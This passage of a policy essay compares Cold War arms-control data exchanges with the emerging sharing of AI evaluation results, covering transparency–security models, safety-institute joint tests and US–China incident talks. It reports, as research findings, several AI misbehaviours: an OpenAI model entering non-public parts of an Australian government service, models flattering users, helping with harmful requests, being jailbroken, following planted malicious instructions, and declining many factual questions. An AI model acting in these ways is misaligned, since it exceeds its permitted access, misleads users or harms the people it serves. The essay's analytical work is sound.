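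In this invented example, two states, A and B, have 500 missiles each, and each wants only to match the other. Each estimates the other's force at between 400 and 900, prepares for the top of the range and orders 400 more, so both end up with 900. If their estimates still range from 20 per cent below the true figure to 80 per cent above it, each now thinks the other may have 1,620 and orders another 720.

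Suppose instead that both had declared their 500 missiles at the start and that inspectors could confirm the figure to within 5 per cent. The range would shrink to between 475 and 525. Each would order 25 missiles instead of 400, so the declaration would cut the first round of orders by about 94 per cent.

This works because the truth is reassuring. Suppose instead that A has 500 missiles and B has 800, and A still estimates that B has 400 to 900. If A was preparing for 900, disclosure still helps a little, because it lowers the top of the range to 840 and A's order from 400 missiles to 340. But few governments pay for the worst case in full. If A was planning for 650, the middle of the range, learning that B has 800 raises its order from 150 missiles to 300.

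| True forces | What A plans for | A's order without disclosure | A's order with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 500, B 500 | Top of the range | 400 | 25 |
| A 500, B 500 | Middle of the range | 150 | 0 |
| A 500, B 800 | Top of the range | 400 | 340 |
| A 500, B 800 | Middle of the range | 150 | 300 |

Disclosure leads the weaker side to order more missiles whenever it had been planning for its rival to have fewer than the rival can now prove it has. B learns that A has no more than 525 missiles. B can then stop building, but it may also decide that now is a good time to make demands.

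An agreed ceiling removes much of the difficulty. If both states accept a limit of 600 missiles, B has to dismantle 200 and A needs at most 100 more to match it. A then learns from B's declaration how many missiles B must dismantle, whereas without a ceiling it would learn only how far behind it is.

The illustration also assumes that the two states arm because of each other. Jerome Wiesner, an American science adviser who introduced the Daedalus issue, thought that each superpower was "running an arms race with itself". In his view, neither would lag for long in developing any new weapon, so each had to work ever harder to stay as safe as it was. A truthful count of existing missiles would not reduce that pressure.

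The strategist Colin Gray was sceptical for a different reason. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), he agreed with the analyst Albert Wohlstetter that calling the Soviet-American rivalry an arms race misled people as much as it informed them. But he also described each country as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes. Governments that watch each other this closely will probably respond to better information, though not necessarily by buying fewer weapons.

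### The transparency–security trade-off

States rarely agree to limit arms, even though limits could save money and inspection could prove that everybody is observing them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to the transparency–security trade-off and presents a model of it. Soviet officials and American scientists had both noticed the problem in the 1950s.

In the model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. The state that might arm decides whether to open itself to monitoring, which can mean admitting inspectors, allowing flights overhead or reporting information. It also decides whether to invest in new weapons, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the investment does not succeed at once, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the other state is open. The watching state can respond with war,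 sanctions or more weapons of its own.

An agreement lasts only if cheating does not pay. Apart from a small discount for gains that come later, the condition is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

*S* is the value the agreement saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and the most a cheat can lose. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with its new weapons than if it were caught without them. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheating becomes known, either because it succeeds and the new weapons appear or because the watching state detects the attempt first.

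A state must watch a rival much more closely if the rival can arm quickly. Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If an attempt to arm has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the watching state must be able to detect at least 22 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, it must be able to detect at least 62.5 per cent.

Suppose the watching state's satellites and spies alone would detect 30 per cent of attempts. That is enough in the slow case, so the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspectors. In the fast case they need an open deal, in which the watched state cooperates.

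Cooperation can be dangerous because the watching state may also learn how to win a war or an arms race. Beyond some degree of openness, that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If that point comes at 80 per cent detection, any arrangement between 62.5 and 80 per cent will suit both sides, but if it comes at 50 per cent, none will. Coe and Vaynman also prove that without this side effect the two states could always reach a deal, however much either was tempted to cheat.

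Inspections reveal more information than lists do, but the trade-off also applies to data exchanges, because a rival can infer more from a list than its sender intended. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state will already have revealed any fact whose disclosure would help it. If so, most of the facts left to exchange would be ones the state would prefer to keep secret.

### Palaces, cupboards and missile factories

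Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Their most striking case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Iraq obstructed them to protect Saddam Hussein's life. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

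On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of the inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Kistiakowsky had earlier misread Soviet silence about missiles in much the same way.

The Iraq case is good evidence that a state with nothing left to declare can have a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off, but the case can't prove that, since Washington also wanted Saddam gone.

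Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count ships or measure their guns. Armies and air forces were harder to limit this way, because conscripts could fill out an army quickly and factories making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections for these forces. Britain refused, partly because some of its military stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level" that was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Disclosing the shortages could have alarmed an ally as well as encouraged an enemy. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and its ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how little Britain had.

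Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with successful ones on the same subject. A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar freeze succeeded in SALT I after satellites made it possible to count silos. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but later realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. In the second round, it asked to monitor only one Soviet missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

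Soviet leaders also changed their minds. According to memoirs and Politburo records, they decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This is a slight problem for the theory, because if the danger looked severe in 1983 and mild in 1987, some of it may have been an excuse that a new leadership stopped accepting. Coe and Vaynman can reply that the proposed inspections had actually become safer. But they judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials believed at the time, and officials who dislike an agreement have reason to exaggerate its risks.

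They note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but they may not be typical. They also test whether rivals can reach agreements and how they monitor them, but not whether disclosure eased tensions afterwards.

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what else is at the site. Inspectors checking a ban on producing nuclear explosive material would visit a small number of large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* applies similar reasoning to technologies with civilian uses. Long-range rockets have only a few uses, but an inspector in a shipyard can see much that is unrelated to the treaty.

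A neutral inspector could in principle solve the problem by reporting only whether each state was complying, but both states would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies. American intelligence penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which suggests why states might not trust one.

### Help for an enemy's targeting

A data exchange does not always make a crisis safer, because it can also give an enemy the locations of targets. In 1960, people hoped that satellites would reassure both sides by watching for preparations to attack, but Schelling warned that a year later the same satellite might look like "a vicious targeting aid". He suggested that rivals might agree not to watch each other's railways, so that each could hide mobile missiles on them. A country whose missiles are hidden has less reason to fire them in a panic.

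One response is to keep locations vague, as the 1988 launch agreement does for submarines. Another is to make the forces harder to destroy. Jervis recalls that some American analysts around 1960 thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. In 1961, the Soviet Union would have taken a serious risk by revealing where its few exposed launchers were. By 1991, it had missiles in protected silos and on submarines, and it gave the Americans the coordinates of its bases.

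Neither reply is very convincing for conventional forces in wartime, so Russia's case for withholding its Vienna Document list in 2023 had some merit, whatever its other motives.

### Only when it is little needed

Gray made a broader objection in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that states hostile enough to need arms control will not be able to agree on it, and that those that can agree have little need of it. If he is right, data exchanges result from good relations and contribute little to them. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies a version of this argument to the present. He argues that because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to change it, the three have no common idea of stability to build on.

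Jervis recognized the danger of assuming that everyone wants the same thing. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they were anxious not to start another unnecessary war. A reassuring exchange of figures with an aggressor could encourage the same mistake.

One answer comes from Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state that cheats gains nothing if monitoring catches it at once, so its ultimate aims do not matter. Rivals also need not sign for the same reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. He cautions against treating negotiations as proof that the parties are becoming more cooperative, which weakens the optimists' case as much as Gray's.

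A War on the Rocks survey of past agreements finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. India and Pakistan's exchange of nuclear site lists is one example. New START's data exchange also continued for eight years after Russia seized Crimea.

But Gray's objection fits the largest exchanges, which are complete lists of forces, fairly well. The INF, CFE and START I declarations all date from 1987 to 1991, when the Cold War was ending. Exchanges that have survived open hostility, such as missile launch notices, are exceptions to his rule, but they disclose much less.

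### Why states wait

In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, examines technologies that nobody has yet deployed. Most arms control deals with weapons that at least one side already has, which Canfil attributes to secrecy. The leading state hides its technology so that others cannot copy it, but general secrecy also makes it hard for the leader to tell how close its rivals are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already deployed.

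Suppose the leader thinks it is five years ahead when it is really one year ahead. It will reject a limit to protect five years of advantage, then discover within a year that it gave up the chance of a limit for only one. Canfil argues that early control appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short. The paper supports this with a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on agreements since 1850.

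If ignorance of relative progress delays arms control, disclosure should bring it forward. But the leader fears being copied, and a state that is catching up may not want to reveal its progress in case the leader speeds up. Both have the least reason to disclose when disclosure would be most useful. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Canfil's later article *The Opacity Trap* (2026) for a related obstacle, which is that states want to keep their options open while still learning how to use a technology.

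### How good the evidence is

There is fairly strong evidence that disclosure improves estimates. American officials were far less uncertain about Russian forces in 2025 than about Soviet forces during the missile gap. Satellites cannot explain all of the improvement, because they cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

It is much harder to show that better estimates led to fewer weapons. The United States kept adding missiles after it learned that there was no missile gap. When forces did shrink, in the late 1980s and 1990s, limits, declarations and inspections were introduced together, around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Comparing forces before and after the START I treaty therefore cannot show how much each contributed.

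States also choose when to disclose. Vaynman, in a 2026 book on cooperation between adversaries, argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then add lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If so, the same upheaval may produce both the data exchange and the calmer relations that follow it. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections, but he also withdrew from Eastern Europe, and the withdrawal reassured NATO more than any data exchange could have.

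The historical examples in *Arms Races and Cooperation* come from arms races that did not end in war. That selection is reasonable for studying how rivals slow down, but it cannot show why some races end in war and others do not. The Vienna Document comes closest to disclosure without arms limits, but nobody can count the crises it prevented.

A better test would compare weapons that two rivals declared to each other with similar weapons they did not declare, over the same years. If disclosure works as its supporters believe, each rival's estimates of the other's undeclared weapons should span a wider range, and each should buy more to counter them. The test would still be imperfect, because states tend not to declare the weapons they most want to hide.

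### What the argument needs

The case for disclosure is therefore conditional. The theory and the treaty record together suggest eight conditions.

| Condition | What is likely to happen without it |
|---|---|
| Countable units | The two sides argue about what the totals mean, as they did over soldiers in Vienna |
| Complete declarations | A true list misleads by what it leaves out, as with the SS-23s |
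| Independent checks | A cautious rival ignores the figures and plans for the worst |
| Slow change | The figures are out of date before anyone can use them, and a cheat may succeed between two checks |
| Tolerable leakage | One side gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement |
| Rough parity or agreed ceilings | The weaker side may learn that it should buy more |
| A forum for disputes | Mistakes and unclear rules look like cheating |
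| State control of the thing declared | A government cannot vouch for its own declaration or correct what is wrong |

The last condition was easy to overlook when governments owned the missiles. Perry World House lists the involvement of private companies as one factor that could make agreements on new technologies less certain and shorter-lived. It considers the problem overstated, however, because commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public.

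Disclosure can sometimes stabilize competition even when one condition is not met, because another can make up for it. Ceilings compensate for unequal forces, and frequent notifications partly compensate for rapid change. A lack of independent checks is harder to make up for, because a government that expects its rival to lie will not be reassured by more figures.

The conditions also matter less for a single notice than for a full list. Notice of a missile test is useful whether or not the two sides are equal, and the other side can check the notice by watching for the launch on radar the next day.

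## AI evaluation results begin to be shared, 2021–2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they announced no exchange of evaluation results. Such exchanges have taken place mainly between allied governments, and once between two competing companies.

A test is a set of tasks and a way of scoring them, while a result is how a particular model performed on them. Most sharing so far has involved tests and methods. This is more like agreeing on a rule for counting missiles than declaring how many a country has.

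### Proposals borrowed from the Cold War

The early proposals were about armed forces. The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out a long list in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. They suggested that countries publish how they test military AI without revealing what it can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to hold strict reviews without publishing its own reviews of particular weapons.

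Horowitz and Scharre saw that if sharing helped a rival learn to test its AI properly, the rival would have fewer accidents but also better weapons. A government would have to decide whether the accidents or the better weapons worried it more.

Horowitz and Scharre also proposed an agreement on autonomous ships and aircraft, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. Other navies can't read a drone's software from outside, but they can see whether it keeps its distance. The agreement might also include a hotline and notifications of planned deployments in disputed areas. Horowitz and Scharre did not overstate what it could achieve, since the United States and China had already signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014 and the incidents had continued.

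Two years later, OpenAI and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's proposals, which included crisis hotlines, incident sharing, joint exercises and "dataset and evaluation sharing". The paper cites the CFE Treaty's data exchanges as a precedent.

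The evaluation sharing discussed at the workshop was much more modest than a CFE declaration. AI companies would share sets of requests that a model ought to refuse, for example about chemical or biological weapons, so that all could measure refusals the same way. Small companies that cannot hire many outside experts would gain the most. American arms export rules were an obstacle because they restrict some technical information even in safety tests. Many companies therefore test only with uncontrolled information. The workshop recommended starting soon, while the datasets would contain only facts that were public but hard to find. Sharing will be riskier if later models discover new dangerous compounds.

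The workshop dealt with results separately, under system cards, in which developers describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. A card can disclose what a model does without explaining how to build it. But outsiders often cannot get the version of the model that the card describes, and Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate their models' abilities. Developers also publish system cards unilaterally, and a card becomes part of a data exchange only if the other side has promised one in return.

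Miotto asked which parts of the Vienna Document could apply to military AI. Software inspections were unlikely, because states would not want to reveal weaknesses in their software and nobody was sure how to verify it. Miotto therefore concentrated on equipment and plans. States could include AI in the information they give about defence budgets, weapons purchases and doctrine. They could explain accidents, such as a drone entering a neighbour's airspace because its navigation failed. They could also demonstrate new equipment, such as a self-driving armoured vehicle, without handing over the software.

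Sending information about defence plans every year would be a data exchange, and explaining an accident would be a notification. Neither would include evaluation results. A demonstration would come closer to sharing results, but the host would choose what to demonstrate. Miotto thought the war in Ukraine made the Vienna Document unlikely to change soon, and suggested that states adopt the measures voluntarily.

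### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024 to test advanced models. Their international network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China was not a founding member.

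At that meeting the members promised to share research findings, results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) notes that they promised to do so only "as appropriate". A member could therefore withhold any particular result, whereas the CFE Treaty required its parties to share data on their tanks.

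In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its two most experienced members, now called the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, had already dropped "safety" from their names.

The network's early work included three joint tests, which the institutes described in public reports.

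| Published | Models | Tasks | What the institutes learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, sticking to the facts in a supplied text, and working in several languages | Small differences in method could change the scores |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Refusing harmful requests in ten languages | Refusals varied with the language and the kind of harm, and so did the reliability of automatic grading |
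| July 2025 | Several models, some of them closed | Acting as agents without leaking data or assisting fraud, and carrying out cyberattacks | The main lessons were about how to run such tests |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in 2024. For the language test, the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese and Telugu. Human reviewers and an AI model both graded the answers, which showed that automatic grading was less reliable in some languages than in others.

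In the 2024 pilot and the language test, the participants used models that anyone could download and compared how they measured them, as if inspectors from several countries had weighed the same missile to check that their scales agreed. No government declared anything about its own AI in any of these exercises, so they were neither data exchanges nor notifications. But comparing methods is useful preparation for a data exchange, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent years arguing over troop figures that they had counted in different ways.

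The American and British institutes have gone further with each other. In late 2024 they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, using access the companies gave them before release, and then published reports. The institutes shared results about models that were not yet public, but they did so between close allies, one model at a time, and only if the companies consented.

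### What allies would rather not tell each other

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, considered what information the British and American institutes should give the rest of the network. For each piece of information, Thurnherr asked whether sharing it would build trust, agreement or capacity, then whether it is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or misuse it. Thurnherr used the answers to sort the information into three groups.

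| Recommendation | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results from tests after release, results from tests before release if shared later |
| Hold back for now | Results from tests before release if shared before release, access to unreleased models, companies' secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

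The group to share by default includes no evaluation results. Companies could stop cooperating if an institute shared their results, and in many cases the institute cannot compel them to provide anything. A leaked result could also point a competitor towards a line of research it would not otherwise have tried. Detailed methods are sensitive because dangerous-capability tests involve elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance, and a criminal could use the same techniques.

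Under this scheme, an institute might share a result after a model's release but should withhold the same result before it. START I, by contrast, required a party to announce new missile production before the first missile left the factory. A rival most wants to hear about a new capability early, which is when Thurnherr thinks even friendly institutes should share the least.

This caution is partly due to the size of the group, and Thurnherr accepts that sensitive results might still go to a single trusted ally. Russia made a similar point about the Vienna Document when it complained that its figures would reach Ukraine. Thurnherr's advice would also change if the institutes gained legal power to demand information from companies. But in 2025, a proposal to send the same results to a rival would have been hard to reconcile with Thurnherr's advice against sending them even to Canada or Japan.

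### Two competitors test each other

The most reciprocal exercise so far was between companies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other, so that the tests would measure the models and not the filters around them.

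Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. It found that o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. All the models from both companies except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or go along with their mistaken beliefs.

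OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

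Anthropic said that a competitor's model behaved better than its own, and OpenAI allowed a competitor to report that two of its models would help with weapons. These unflattering results make the exercise more convincing than a system card. But neither company revealed much that was secret, because the models were already on sale and a paying customer could have run many of the same tests.

This was closer to a pair of inspections by mutual consent than to a data exchange, since neither company declared its own results to the other on a schedule. In 2026 the two companies were reportedly discussing a second round, which would begin to show whether the arrangement could become regular.

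### Testing a rival's models without asking

A government can test a downloadable model without the developer's help. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

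CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models.

These evaluations resemble national technical means. They are not data exchanges or notifications, because the Chinese companies declared nothing to the American government. CAISI cannot test a model that a Chinese company has not released, just as satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile.

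CAISI is also not neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek findings as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. A Chinese official would have good reason to read the report partly as advertising for American products. The figures may still be right, and other researchers can check them by downloading the DeepSeek models.

Chinese companies have released many of their strongest models for download, while OpenAI and Anthropic let users reach their best models only through their own services. China therefore has less opportunity to test American models in depth than the United States has to test Chinese ones, and it might have more to gain from an equal exchange of evaluations. In the 1950s the United States had more to gain from an equal exchange, because the Soviet Union was the secretive side.

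### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments began discussing the subject in earnest around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, doubted there would be any such talks if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own "best practices" and values into the guardrails and then take them to the rest of the world. China was unlikely to see talks on these terms as an exchange between equals.

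On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a way for each country to alert the other to AI incidents. *Bessent* (ABC News, 2026) describes it as a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese-language report *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (星島日報, 2026) mentions an emergency hotline and the danger of AI agents that escape control. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Leaving them out was sensible if the aim was a quick agreement, since the 1988 agreement on missile launches lasted partly because it was separate from larger disputes.

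Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue as part of that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then met Trump in Washington. On 26 September, both governments announced they would set up an incident channel and hold an AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls China's one-page statement "light on details".

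China's foreign ministry called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House said the two presidents had chosen the new term for the technologies the arrangement covers. Bessent speaks of incidents involving "SI models", so the difference could matter later if one side thinks the channel covers every AI system and the other thinks it covers only the most advanced.

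Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command of the technology, and set up a direct channel for prompt alerts about serious incidents. This is the US account, and China's public summary did not list those subjects.

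| Question | Public position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will the governments talk about AI? | Both have agreed to |
| Will they alert each other to incidents? | Both have agreed to set up a channel, but Bessent gave no start date |
| What counts as a reportable incident? | Not defined |
| Who will staff the channel? | Not announced |
| What should a government do after an alert? | Not defined |
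| Will they exchange methods of testing? | Expected by the United States, not listed in China's summary |
| Will they exchange evaluation results? | Not mentioned in Bessent's speech or China's summary |

The gaps in the table come from *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) and an earlier EconoTimes report on the planned alert channel. The U.S.-China dialogue is neither a data exchange nor a notification, and swapping testing methods would not make it one. The incident channel is meant to carry notifications, but the event that would trigger one is not yet specified. The 1988 agreement, by contrast, specifies which missile launches a country must announce, how far ahead, through which office and with what details.

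An incident disclosed by OpenAI shows why the reporting threshold matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records of individual patients. An American official might reasonably decide not to report this to Beijing, either because it was not serious enough or because the system was Australian. But a Chinese official who read about it later could reasonably ask what else the Americans had withheld. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

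The case also shows that a government may not be the first to know about an AI incident. A military knows when it is about to launch a missile, but an AI incident may begin inside a company, which would have to tell its government before the government could tell anyone else.

A channel needs staff who pass its messages on. In 1995, Norway's notice of a research rocket launch never reached the Russian officers watching the radar. A channel can also fail because one side refuses to answer. Shoker and colleagues recall that in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the American and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had such a habit because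 they handled routine messages every day, whereas a channel used only to report serious incidents might be silent for months.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even these. The information exchanged would resemble what Thurnherr thinks allied institutes should share by default, and evaluation results would be left for later.

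EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for that month's round of the dialogue, although Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen that week. It is unclear whether the round took place.

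## Can an AI evaluation be declared and checked like a weapon?

If the United States and China agreed to exchange evaluation results, their negotiators would first have to design a form. To report a missile's arrival at a base under New START, an officer filled in a form with the missile's identifier, its launcher and the date. An official reporting an AI model's test score might have several accurate scores to choose from.

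### One model, several true scores

ARC Prize, an American foundation, tests AI models on small games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gives results for one model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and stores its notes. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The other harness also preserved its earlier reasoning from one request to the next. The testers also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The table rounds the cost of each test to the nearest $100.

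| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness that preserves reasoning | Cost, standard harness | Cost, harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

An official could truthfully report that Astra scored 38.6 per cent or 99.9 per cent. A spending limit would not have determined which score to report, because the worst of these eight results was also the most expensive: with less reasoning, the model needed more moves to finish a game. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent score. A government that wanted its rival to relax could report one of the others.

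Spending more does sometimes improve results. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, found that Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on Astra, solved nine for $1,888.

Results also vary from one run to the next. FrontierMath is a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

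The formula for the odds of catching a false New START entry also shows why the number of attempts matters in an AI evaluation. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 40 per cent in ten attempts and 92 per cent in fifty. A tester who tries only once will therefore probably record a failure, even though an attacker who can keep trying may need just one success.

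The test can also be wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed published scores because of faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records. In May, a review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version appeared in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones in Tier 4. A government that had declared a score in April would have had to revise it in June, even if the model had not changed.

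A rival might also ask who had seen the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. There is no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Chinese officials would still want a test that no American company had paid for.

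The nuclear treaties had a milder version of this problem. A Trident II missile counted as eight warheads under START I and as an average of four or five under New START, and both figures were correct under their treaty's counting rule. The negotiators dealt with this by agreeing on the rule first. A counting rule for AI would have to fix the version of the test, the harness, the reasoning effort, the budget, the number of attempts and the amount of human help.

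*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) comes close to such a rule. It gave five AI models the same 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, a published harness and no human help. A computer checks every proof. Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent, and the other four models solved none.

These five scores are comparable, but they are not upper limits. Adamczewski and Bloom note that AI had resolved several well-known open problems in the preceding months, though the number of attempts and the cost were often undisclosed. A rival government is more interested in what a model can do with a state's budget than in what it can do for $300.

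START I offers a partial remedy. It normally counted a new missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had released in a test. Each side could similarly declare its score under the agreed rule, along with the best score it had ever obtained and the method used. Negotiators could therefore probably make AI scores as comparable as tank counts. But a score is only indirect evidence of what the other side fears, whereas the CFE Treaty counted the feared tanks themselves.

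### A list that includes unreleased models

More than half of the Soviet missiles on the INF list were in storage, where satellites could not count them. The nearest equivalent in AI is an unreleased model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had one, called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared stronger than the company's best model on sale. Anthropic used it "heavily" for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, and had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

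A foreign government that had tested every Anthropic product would have missed Model 2. It would have learned of the model only because Anthropic chose to describe it in a public risk report.

A complete list of models would be impractical because a developer saves many versions during training, makes variants by training a model further, and can copy any of them like other files. The parties would have to list something else, and any choice would leave something out.

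| What each side would list | How a rival could check it | What the list would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Models that staff or customers use | Test the released ones and inspect the company's servers for the rest | Finished models that nobody has put to work yet |
| Training runs above an agreed amount of computing | Compare records from the chips with electricity use | Later improvements and smaller specialised models |
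| Large data centres and their chips | Use satellite images, purchase records and serial numbers | What the models inside can do |

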